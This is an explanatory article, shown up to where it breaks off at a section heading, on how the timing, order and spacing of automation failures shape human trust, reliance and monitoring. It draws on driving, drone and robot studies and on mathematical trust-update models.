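# How the timing, order and spacing of automation failures affect human trust and monitoring

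## Trust, monitoring and what a failure rate leaves out

People who supervise automated systems, such as pilots using an autopilot or drivers of partly automated cars, learn what to expect by watching the system work and sometimes fail. An automation failure is any event in which the system does not do what the situation requires, whether or not it alerts the user. Engineers usually summarise these events as a failure rate, the number of failures per hour, kilometre or trial. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, also look at the failure schedule, meaning when the failures occur, where they fall among the successes and how far apart they are.

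Two systems can fail at the same rate but on very different schedules. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed the early research and found no single level of reliability at which people stop trusting a system. They concluded that trust depends on the timing and consequences of the failures and on what the person had expected.

Suppose a driver supervises a car that steers itself and controls its own speed on a 60-minute motorway drive. Three times, the car drifts towards the lane marking without warning, and the driver has to steer it back. Here are four possible timings for these failures.

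| Schedule | Failures at minute | What the driver has seen by minute 30 | What the driver has seen by minute 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) All in the first ten minutes | 3, 6, 9 | Three failures, then 21 clean minutes | Three failures, then 51 clean minutes |
| (b) All in the last ten minutes | 51, 54, 57 | No failures | 51 clean minutes, then three failures, the last 3 minutes ago |
| (c) Evenly spaced | 8, 28, 48 | Two failures 20 minutes apart, the last 2 minutes ago | Three failures 20 minutes apart, the last 12 minutes ago |
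| (d) Back to back in the middle | 27, 28, 29 | 27 clean minutes, then three failures, the last a minute ago | One cluster of failures, then 31 clean minutes |

The failure rate is three per hour in every row, but no driver has experienced that rate by minute 30. Under (a) and (d), the driver has seen three failures in half an hour, or six per hour. The rate so far is four per hour under (c) and zero under (b).

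Expectations at minute 30 probably differ even more. The driver in (a) may think the trouble is over, or that it had to do with the road near the start. The driver in (b) has no reason to expect a failure and doesn't know what one looks like. The driver in (c) might start to look out for another failure at about minute 48. The driver in (d) has just seen three failures in a row and can't tell whether the problem is permanent or temporary (Lee and See call these chronic and acute failures).

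By minute 60 each driver has seen three failures, but their expectations still differ. The driver in (a) may barely think about failures any more, while the driver in (b) has good reason to expect a fourth within minutes. In (c) the next failure seems due at minute 68, and the driver in (d) may remember a single bad episode instead of three failures. These are guesses about a sensible driver, and real drivers may respond differently.

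### Trust, reliance, monitoring and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, such as leaving the system switched on, following its advice or checking it less. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A driver may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may use a system they distrust because their workload is too high. People's confidence in their own ability also matters. Lee and See cite a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city, who felt able to find their own way.

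Monitoring means watching the system and the road for signs that intervention is needed. Researchers often measure it by gaze, and they measure trust by asking. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, did both, and also counted how often people took over. Their 40 drivers sat in a simulator with a video to watch and rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times per drive. One drive was sunny and uneventful. The next had heavy rain, poor visibility, four slight swerves and a threatened cut in pay for bad driving. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8, manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive, and the share of time spent looking at the video dropped from 42% to 27%. The three measures moved together there. (Everyone did the calm drive first, which isn't ideal, although the researchers argue that practice should have raised trust in the second drive.)

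Trust and monitoring do not always change together. A driver can watch the road closely and still leave the braking to the car. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track experiment that produced this situation. Seventy-six people supervised a car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle without trouble. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Then the vehicle in front steered out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object, although the researchers had told them beforehand that the system had limits and that they were responsible for supervising it.

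In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues re-examined the video of those drives. All but one of the participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of the people who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, nearly half never began to steer, and none braked. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer earlier.

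All 21 crashes came from the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the event, and none from the 26 who reported low trust. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings, and more than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Just before the crash, though, the drivers were looking at the object and waiting for the car to deal with it, which eye tracking would have counted as good monitoring.

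Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do at that time. Trust above the system's abilities is overtrust, and trust below them is distrust. Suppose the failures in schedule (a) came from faded lane markings in the first ten minutes of the route. A driver whose trust reflected the average failure rate for the hour would trust the car too much during those ten minutes and too little for the other 50. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows such changes in ability.

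### How trust changes what people get to see

Lee and See describe a closed loop between trust and reliance. People base much of their trust in a system on the performance they observe, and they adjust that trust as they see more. Trust, along with workload, self-confidence and other pressures, affects how far they rely on the system, which in turn determines how much of its later performance they see.

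People check a highly trusted system less often, so they can miss some of its faults, and their trust may keep growing on a record that looks cleaner than it is. In the calm drive run by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers looked at the video 42% of the time. Suppose a driver with that habit meets three brief failures that only a glance at the road would reveal, and suppose the glances fall at random. The chance of seeing all three is about one in five, and the chance of seeing none is about one in thirteen, yet the log would show three failures per hour for every such driver. In an extreme case from Lee and See's review, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

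When trust is low, the loop can keep people from seeing the automation succeed. A driver who switches the system off at minute 9 of schedule (a) never sees the 51 failure-free minutes that follow, and so has no evidence to revise a bad first impression. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of automation. Someone can ignore a device that highlights possible targets on a screen and still notice whether its highlights are right. But when automation carries out an action, such as running a pump, a person who has gone back to manual control can't see how well it would have done. Lee and See suggest this as one possible reason why, in an early experiment, trust did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable.

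The same mechanism can turn a small difference in trust between two people into a large one within an hour. The person who starts with slightly more trust switches the system on and sees it work, while the other stays in manual control and doesn't.

### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the driver

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the car steers and controls speed while the driver supervises the whole time. If the car misses something, the driver has to notice it unaided, which can be hard even for someone who is looking. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later when they supervised a Level 2 system than when they drove themselves.

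At Level 3, the system does all the driving under the conditions it was designed for. The driver may do other things but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, explains that the car still needs a person because a system that can do all the driving within those conditions may be unable to bring the car to a safe state by itself when something goes wrong.

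According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a Level 3 driver must respond to takeover requests and also to "evident" failures in the vehicle. (DDT stands for dynamic driving task, the driving itself.) It may not be clear which failures would be evident to someone watching a film. A Level 2 driver who supervises the system properly sees most of its performance, while a Level 3 driver may legitimately see little of it beyond the takeover requests.

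In a silent failure, the system gives no warning and still indicates that it is active. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues describe the typical case, in which the car has not detected a hazard, or has planned a path that conflicts with it, and keeps driving. They think such failures are likely to be the more common and more dangerous kind at Level 2, though they give no count. They also note that most experiments have studied takeover requests instead.

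A system limit, by contrast, is a situation that the system detects is beyond its abilities and for which it issues a takeover request. Drivers plausibly take such a request as some evidence that the car can detect its own limits, and a silent failure as evidence that a normal-looking display doesn't guarantee the automation is working.

Papers use the term "silent failure" differently. Pipkorn and colleagues reserve it for a system that malfunctions, and they call the garbage bag on the test track a "system limitation" because the researchers had declared it in advance. The two look the same to the driver. For questions about what drivers observe and learn, the absence of a warning matters more than what the manual says, so the garbage bag counts as a silent failure.

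A system can also fail by missing a real hazard or by raising a false alarm, where it warns or brakes when there is no hazard. Lee and See report a related distinction between automation that people leave alone as long as it indicates normal operation and automation that prompts them to act, such as a hazard warning. After misses, people can no longer assume that the road is clear when the system is quiet. False alarms make warnings less reliable, and people tend to respond more slowly to warnings after experiencing false alarms.

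Misses and false alarms also differ in how visible they are. Drivers almost always notice when a car brakes for nothing, but they may not notice a miss if they were looking elsewhere and no harm followed. Drivers who experience three misses may therefore notice fewer failures than drivers who experience three false alarms at the same times.

### Position, order and gap

A failure schedule has three features that could affect people separately. Position is how far into the period of use a failure falls, order is where failures sit in the sequence of successes and failures, and gap is the time between one failure and the next. Order and gap are easy to confuse. If a car fails at three junctions in a row, the order is the same whether the junctions are one minute apart or twenty, but the gap differs.

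Experimenters would like to change one feature and hold the others still. In a session of fixed length they can't quite do it. With three failures in 60 minutes, four stretches of time have to add up:

time before the first failure + first gap + second gap + time after the last failure = 60 minutes

Schedule (a), 3 + 3 + 3 + 51, and schedule (b), 51 + 3 + 3 + 3, have the same gaps between failures, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of position. The driver in (b) has 51 minutes of good experience before the first failure and 3 minutes after the last one in which to regain trust, against 51 minutes in (a). The driver in (b) has also been watching for most of an hour, by which time people tend to get worse at detecting rare events (the vigilance decrement). The effect of spacing is also hard to isolate. Moving from the cluster in (d), 27 + 1 + 1 + 31, to the even spacing in (c),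 8 + 20 + 20 + 12, makes the first failure 19 minutes earlier and the last one 19 minutes later. A longer session would leave room for wider gaps, but it would also increase fatigue and lower the failure rate.

In the third drive of the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, half of the participants met two strong swerves early in a 33-kilometre route and the other half met them late. At 130 km/h, the early group had roughly eleven minutes of driving left after the second swerve began, and the late group had roughly three. A trust score averaged over the whole drive, or taken once at the end, would reflect both how far trust fell and how long it had to recover. The researchers therefore compared the ratings just before and just after the failure.

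Trust also tends to build up during a drive, so a late failure can lower it by more. The study therefore measured the drop as a percentage of the earlier rating. This is sensible, but percentages are slightly awkward on a scale that starts at 1. A fall from 6 to 4 and a fall from 4.5 to 3 are both 33%, yet the first covers 40% of the distance to the bottom of the scale and the second 43%.

Earlier experience was harder to remove, because by the third drive everyone had already spent about half an hour with the automation and had felt the slight swerves in the rain. Even an "early" failure therefore came fairly late in their experience with the system. The researchers told participants that each drive used a different version of it, which may have helped. Testing every person on both schedules would create a different problem, because people often respond unusually badly to the first failure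 after a long faultless period (the first-failure effect), and each person can experience a first failure only once.

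## How trust changes after each success and failure

Ebinger and colleagues expressed each fall in trust as a percentage of the rating just before the failure. This measure makes sense if a failure removes a fixed share of a person's trust. It can mislead if that share shrinks with experience, or if a failure removes the same number of points regardless of the starting level. Researchers have proposed update rules (formulas that calculate trust after an event from trust before it) for each of these patterns. Under some of these rules, the order of failures doesn't affect the final level of trust.

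### An observer who only counts

Imagine a user who believes that a system has some fixed chance of success, the same on every occasion, and who wants to estimate it. At the start this user considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Statisticians write that starting belief as Beta(1,1). Beta(α, β) is a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, with mean α/(α + β). Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, so the user's estimate is

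estimate = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

After 18 successes and 2 failures, the formula gives 19/22, or 0.86. It uses only the totals, so the result is the same wherever the two failures fell. If the chance of success is always p, every sequence of 18 successes and 2 failures has the same probability, p¹⁸(1 − p)². The order therefore holds no information about p, and the user can reasonably ignore it.

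Order does affect the estimates before the final one. When the first failure comes after n successes, the estimate drops from (n + 1)/(n + 2) to (n + 1)/(n + 3), a relative drop of 1/(n + 3). A first failure after two successes lowers the estimate by 20%, while one after 18 successes lowers it by about 5%, because the user has more evidence by then.

A counting user also reacts more to failures than to successes, even without a bias against failure. After 8 successes and 2 failures, the user's estimate of the automation's reliability is 0.75. One more success would raise it to 0.77, while one more failure would lower it to 0.69, a change three times as large. The ratio of the drop to the rise is always the current estimate divided by its distance from 1, here 0.75/0.25. A failure therefore changes the estimate more than a success does whenever the estimate is above one half.

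All of this holds only if the chance of success stays fixed. In practice it can change because a camera gets dirty, the manufacturer updates the software, or the car reaches a road the system handles less well. When reliability may be changing, order matters, because recent events are better evidence about the present. A crude way to allow for this is to count only the last ten of 20 occasions. The estimate is then 11/12 (0.92) if the two failures came at positions 2 and 3, which are no longer counted, and 9/12 (0.75) if they came at positions 19 and 20.

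### Giving recent events more weight

Instead of cutting off old events at a fixed point, a user can let them fade. A simple rule of this kind uses two numbers, a and b, and writes T for trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

after a success, T becomes T + a(1 − T)

after a failure, T becomes T(1 − b)

A success raises trust by a fraction a of the gap between current and complete trust, and a failure lowers it by a fraction b of its current level. Each new event also reduces the effect of all earlier events on current trust.

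Suppose a is 0.05, b is 0.30, trust starts at 0.5, and the user sees 20 interactions, two of them failures. These numbers are chosen for convenience, not fitted to anyone's ratings. If the failures come at positions 2 and 3, trust rises to 0.53, falls to 0.37 and then 0.26, and rises to 0.69 over the next 17 successes. If they come at positions 19 and 20, trust first rises to 0.80 and then falls to 0.56 and 0.39. The table compares these results with those of the counting user.

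| Rule | Positions of the two failures | Trust before, between and after the failures | Trust at the end | Mean over the session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | 2 and 3 | 0.67, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Counting | 19 and 20 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recency-weighted | 2 and 3 | 0.53, 0.37, 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Recency-weighted | 19 and 20 | 0.80, 0.56, 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

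Under the recency-weighted rule, each failure lowers trust by the same 30%, but which failures appear more damaging depends on how trust is measured. Late failures appear worse if trust is rated only at the end of the session, while early failures appear worse if ratings are averaged over the whole session.

The session mean is the more misleading of the two measures. It differs between early and late failures even for the counting user, whose final belief doesn't depend on order. So a lower mean after early failures can't show that people give those failures extra weight. The mean may be lower only because more of the session came after a failure.

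In the illustration, the first late failure lowers trust by 0.24 points and the first early one by 0.16. Ebinger and colleagues avoided this difference by using percentages. Recovery time differs even more. About five successes make up for one failure when trust is at 0.5, compared with about fifteen when it is at 0.8.

### Models fitted to people's ratings

The best-known equation for trust over time comes from an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, with pump faults introduced on trials 26 and 40, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every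 trial.

Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model, which predicts each rating from the one before it and from recent events. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, print the equation with its coefficients. With the products multiplied out it reads:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

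Performance is a percentage of the best the plant could do. The fault term is coded 1, 2, 3 or 4 for a pump that misses its setting by 15, 20, 30 or 35%, respectively.

By this equation, if a fault of code 2 lasts for one trial and doesn't reduce performance, trust immediately drops by 1.48 points, whether it was at 9 or at 5. One trial later, trust is only 0.25 points below its earlier level, and after five trials less than 2% of the original drop remains. A brief fault early in a long session would therefore barely affect a rating taken at the end.

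Raeth and Reising also explain why the equation uses information from only one trial back. When Lee and Moray added information from two or three trials back, the fit did not improve. The previous trust rating already sums up much of what came before, so this result doesn't mean that the operators had forgotten everything older. Faults started on only two of the trials, so the data probably couldn't show much about long memories. The equation is also limited as a general law, because with performance at 100% and no faults, it settles at 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10.

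For a cockpit aid, Raeth and Reising replaced the single previous value with a weighted average of many past values. The weights fell steeply with the age of an event for simulated novices, so the latest events dominated, and more gently for experienced pilots. A pilot with unlimited experience would weight the whole past equally, which comes close to the counting user. The idea that novices should be most sensitive to recent failures is appealing, but Raeth and Reising based it on their reading of the literature and did not fit it to pilots' ratings.

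Later models return to the Beta curve. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, let a success add a personal weight w_s to α and a failure add a different weight w_f to β. Each person also has starting values α₀ and β₀, which stand for the attitude they bring along. Predicted trust is again α/(α + β):

trust = (α₀ + w_s × successes) / (α₀ + β₀ + w_s × successes + w_f × failures)

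For most participants, the fitted weight for failures, w_f, was larger than the weight for successes, w_s. Final trust still depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, not their order, because an early failure adds the same amount to β as a late one. As with simple counting, the immediate drop in trust after a failure shrinks as experience accumulates.

Guo and Yang fitted their model to data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. The participants steered with a joystick while the drones' threat detector, which was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, flagged possible dangers. After learning from a person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Lee and Moray equation had an error of 0.101 on the same data. The comparison is a little unfair to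 the older equation, because Guo and Yang limited its inputs to the detector's successes and failures. They attribute their model's advantage mainly to most people's ratings settling down over the session, which a linear equation can't reproduce.

The detector's reliability never changed during a session, so users had little reason to give recent events more weight. Guo and Yang list constant ability among the assumptions that future work should relax. Their result is good evidence that trust stabilises when reliability is steady, but much weaker evidence that order doesn't matter when reliability changes.

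Settled levels of trust can't decide between the rules either. If a system succeeds with probability r, trust in the weighted Beta model settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

The recency-weighted rule has the same long-run average, with a in place of w_s and b in place of w_f. If a system works nine times in ten, a person who gives failures twice the weight of successes would on average end up at a trust rating of about 0.82 under either rule, though the ratings along the way would differ.

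In a small experiment reported in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants saw a robot succeed and then fail in each of two successive tasks. Trust fell by 25% at the first failure (from 76.5 to 57.0) and by 27% at the second (from 74.2 to 54.1). If a user had simply counted successes and failures, starting from Beta(1,1), trust would have fallen by 25% and then 17%. The nearly constant percentage seems to fit the recency-weighted rule better, but the evidence is weak because there are only two data points, the tasks differed, and the robot had apologised after the first failure.

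Other researchers have estimated a separate effect on trust for each kind of event. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a linear model fitted to data from people who watched a robot clear a table. The events included the robot picking up a water bottle and the person stopping it at a wine glass. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) describes a similar model based on an online study of driving incidents. Trust tended to rise when people let the car handle an incident, and to stay level or fall when they took over. Takeovers are hard to score because the person who intervenes never finds out whether the car would have coped.

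What counts as a failure can also change the fitted weights. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates its trust estimate many times within a single task, so the estimate falls when a robot approaches an obstacle too fast, even if the robot finishes the task. The fitted weights were 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, so failure weighed only 20% more than success.

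Trust also depends on what happens just after a failure. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) fitted a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves between unobserved levels of trust with probabilities that depend on events. While doing a second task, participants either let a delivery robot drive itself or steered it by hand. After a failure, long explanations were the most effective at restoring trust, and denying the failure was the most effective at preventing a loss of trust.

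### Different people, different rules

An average curve can hide people whose trust hardly responds to the system's record. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed roughly as the Beta model predicts; "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low throughout.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same groups among 130 people who did a similar drone task for 100 trials with a poorer detector, right only 62 to 70% of the time. They counted 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. (Yang worked on both studies, and the method sorts people by their average trust and by how badly the Beta model fits them, so it's not surprising that the groups resemble each other.)

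Across all 130 participants, the average weight was 2.57 for a failure and 1.64 for a success. But among the Bayesian decision makers, successes had a slightly larger weight than failures (2.21 against 1.88). At the start, a failure would still have moved their trust about one and a half times as far as a success, because their trust began above the midpoint of the scale. The disbelievers had a weight of 6.48 for failures and 0.43 for successes.

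The fitted starting values suggest that a single event changed the typical participant's trust very little. For the Bayesian decision makers, α₀ and β₀ averaged 232 and 128, so a failure on the first trial would have removed only about half a percent of their trust. That figure is rough because it comes from averages over people. In this model, the sum of α and β determines both how slowly trust changes and how much scatter to expect in the ratings, so someone who rates very consistently will tend to get a large sum.

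Disbelievers also checked the pictures themselves more often, on 78% of trials compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. This lowered their tracking scores, and they did not detect significantly more threats. The timing of the detector's failures may make little difference to people who check that often regardless of what it does.

Drivers seem to vary in a similar way. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, a 2021 study of takeovers in automated driving, divided its participants into confident and sceptical groups. According to Chung and Yang, the study's data showed that the confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly after a violation and regained more of it.

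This variety makes small experiments harder to interpret. If about a fifth of people are disbelievers, two randomly assigned groups of 20 can easily differ by two or three disbelievers, and the effect of that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the failure schedule. Sorting people beforehand doesn't yet seem to solve this. Chung and Yang predicted people's groups from seven personality and attitude scores with 70% accuracy, but 91 of the 130 participants (also 70%) were Bayesian decision makers, so assigning everyone to that group would have been about as accurate overall.

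### The same error can cost different amounts of trust

Yang and colleagues examined individual changes in trust more closely than most researchers have. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes on a distracting memory task. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw one of these pictures and a new one. They chose the one they thought they had seen before, received advice from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. After every trial they rated their trust in the aid, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

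This design separates the aid's performance from the person's own ability and from the final result. The average changes in trust were as follows, excluding two combinations that were too rare to analyse.

| First answer, unaided | Aid's advice | Final answer | Mean change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
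| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice moved trust about two and a half to three times as far as good advice in otherwise matching trials. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the common finding that failures affect trust more than successes do, and the difference held even though the least reliable aid failed 12 times in 40. However, much of the difference may arise because trust had more room to fall than to rise on the scale. Average trust at the end of the session was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, or about 71 overall. At that level, the trust of a user who counted successes and failures equally would still move 2.4 times as far after a failure.

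The drop in trust after bad advice also depended on the outcome. When participants had the right answer and the aid contradicted them, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up wrong and by 3.7 if they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. They found no matching effect for good outcomes. Trust rose by 1.9 points when participants accepted good advice and by 1.6 when they rejected it and got the answer wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

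The change in trust also depended on whether participants had first answered correctly on their own. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when their first answer was wrong and by 1.2 when it was right. Bad advice seemed to lower trust more when their first answer was right (5.0 points against 4.2), but that difference was only marginal (p = 0.07). The researchers call both a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own unaided performance.

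The outcome result has a weakness that matters for experiments on timing, because the researchers controlled the advice but the participants determined the outcome by switching or keeping their answers. People who switched from a right answer were probably less sure of it. They had also acted on the aid's mistake, so their extra loss of trust may come from having relied on the aid as much as from the bad result.

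Suppose an experimenter used this aid to compare early and late failures, and the late ones happened to fall on harder pictures, where people were quicker to give up a right answer. Trust might then fall by 5.0 points after a late failure and 3.7 after an early one. Late failures would look 35% more damaging even if timing had no effect.

Using identical pictures wouldn't fully solve the problem. After a long run of good advice, people may trust the aid more, follow it more often and so be wrong more often when it fails. A driver who would correct a swerve in the tenth minute may be too tired to correct the same swerve near the end of an hour. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, the same planned failure ended in a collision for some drivers while others avoided one, so the drivers had different experiences even though the car had done the same thing.

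Timing can also matter more when each failure removes more trust. In the recognition task, a failure removed very roughly 6% of trust, far less than the 30% in the illustration or the 25 to 27% in the robot experiment. If b is 0.06 instead of 0.30, the two schedules in the illustration end at 0.78 and 0.71 instead of 0.69 and 0.39. A study of mild failures could therefore find almost no effect of timing while a study of serious failures finds a large one, even if everyone's trust followed the same rule.

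To isolate the effect of timing, experimenters have to hold the kind of failure constant, including the size of the error, its consequences, whether the person could have managed without help, and any apology or explanation afterwards. Comparing only people who had the same outcome selects different sorts of people from the early-failure and late-failure groups. In a simulator, it may be better to script the outcome, for example by having the car correct every swerve itself at the same moment.

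## The first failure after reliable service

The term "first-failure effect" covers two separate claims. One is that people respond worse to the first failure after a long faultless period than to later failures. The other is that the first failure reduces trust more than later ones do. Either could be true without the other. A driver might steer around an obstacle in time but never trust the car again, or might hit it, blame bad luck and trust the car as before.

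The performance claim is hard to test because a poor response to a first failure has to be compared with something. There were 21 crashes among 76 drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track study, but none of those drivers met the object while driving manually, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the automation. Researchers have compared first failures with second failures, with the same event under manual control, and with first failures after a shorter period of reliable service, but the results have been mixed.

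### From fewer checks to late action

The usual explanation is that people who see a system work well check it less and come to expect it to keep working, so they are slow to recognise a failure and act late.

According to *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), what people attend to depends on how noticeable the information is, how much effort it takes to look, how likely a look is to reveal something useful, and how serious it would be to miss it. A long run without failures makes each look seem less useful, so a driver who has glanced up fifty times and found nothing wrong has less reason to glance up again.

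In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When a red light signalled a fault, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, and participants could accept it or first look up the readings needed to verify it. Each reading appeared for ten seconds after a mouse click, so the researchers could record what participants looked at. In the two groups that worked for two hours, participants who had met one wrong diagnosis at the start looked up 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's later, correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for participants who had seen only correct diagnoses.

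The gap is small, and checking did not decline significantly over the two hours. Reichenbach and colleagues had suspected that good experiences would reinforce carelessness step by step. Instead, a clean record seems to have left people slightly less careful from the first half hour onwards, with no sign that the carelessness kept growing. (The students had trained for about four hours and had heard a warning to check every diagnosis, which may have helped.)

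In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) studied 54 of the test-track drivers and linked three habits before the failure to a higher risk of crashing: looking little at the road ahead, keeping the gaze concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to attention reminders. Fewer checks don't explain the concentrated gaze very well, because these drivers look at the road a great deal. They may be looking without much thought.

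Evidence that people expect the system to cope comes mostly from what they said afterwards, as with the test-track drivers who had counted on the car to act. Of those who crashed, 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act, though the crash could have influenced their answers.

Pipkorn and colleagues used video to time when drivers recognised an object ahead and when they acted. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, as the car passed over a crest. The vehicle in front then hid it until about 3 seconds before. Drivers with high and low trust in the car's ability to handle the event showed surprise at nearly the same moment, at medians of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object, respectively. But the high-trust drivers started to steer at 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.9 for the others. At 70 km/h, this means they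 were about 16 metres closer to the object when they started to steer.

As a group, the high-trust drivers noticed the object in time but took longer to act. Late recognition may still have distinguished those of them who crashed from those who did not. The drivers who crashed seemed to show surprise later, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

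Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay in terms of looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets nearer. A driver who expects the car to brake will accept more looming before concluding that something is wrong. They cite a simulator study in which adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the vehicle ahead, failed without warning. Drivers using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake. The explanation is plausible, but the test-track data can't confirm it, because some drivers may just take longer to register looming, whatever they expect of the car.

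People can check all the relevant readings and still fail to recognise that an automated aid is wrong. At the end of the spacecraft task, 11 of the 88 students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not looked up everything they needed. The other five had, so from their clicks alone their errors would look like informed bad judgement. But four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but gave no clear reason for following it. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings.

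### Longer periods of good service

If reliable service makes the first failure hard to handle, more reliable service should make it harder. Two sets of flight-simulation experiments partly support this.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman compared how well people detected a single failure in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session and in the last ten. One group did three tasks at once: tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. Another group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual detection task. More people in the three-task and visual detection groups caught the early failure than the late one. The group that only monitored the engines detected failures equally well in both periods.

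People who monitored only the engine hadn't become worse at catching the failure by the end of the session, even though the automation had been as reliable for them as for the people doing three tasks. Unless the group was too small to reveal a decline, half an hour of reliable automation is not enough by itself to make people miss a failure. Competing tasks seem to contribute, perhaps because they give people more useful things to attend to. But performance also fell in the simple task, which had no competing tasks, and that looks more like the ordinary vigilance decrement. The late failure followed both more reliable service and more time on watch, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

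Unlike the test-track study, Molloy and Parasuraman's study compared automation with manual control. In the three-task group, people were worse at detecting the automation's single failure than they were at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control.

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) studied how experience over three sessions affects monitoring. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Their monitoring became worse as they gained experience. When the system was more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well, and demanding displays also worsened monitoring. Bailey and Scerbo spread the reliable service over several sessions, so tiredness within a single session is a less likely explanation for the decline. High trust may not be the cause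 of the poorer monitoring either, because a more reliable system also gives people fewer failures to practise detecting.

The spacecraft experiment showed no such trend. Reichenbach and colleagues varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final wrong one, and whether participants also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Each of the four groups had 22 people.

| Correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one | Followed the wrong advice, no earlier failure | Followed the wrong advice, one earlier failure |
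| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, in half an hour | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20, in two hours | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Among people with no earlier failure, six followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses, while three did so after twenty correct diagnoses. The researchers had expected the opposite, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

The red light may explain why these results differ from those of the flight simulations. In the spacecraft task, it came on whenever there was a fault, so participants always knew when to check the aid. Participants in the flight simulations had to notice the failure unprompted, so any loss of vigilance would have harmed their performance more. Drivers supervising Level 2 cars are in much the same position as the flight simulator participants.

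### First and second failures compared

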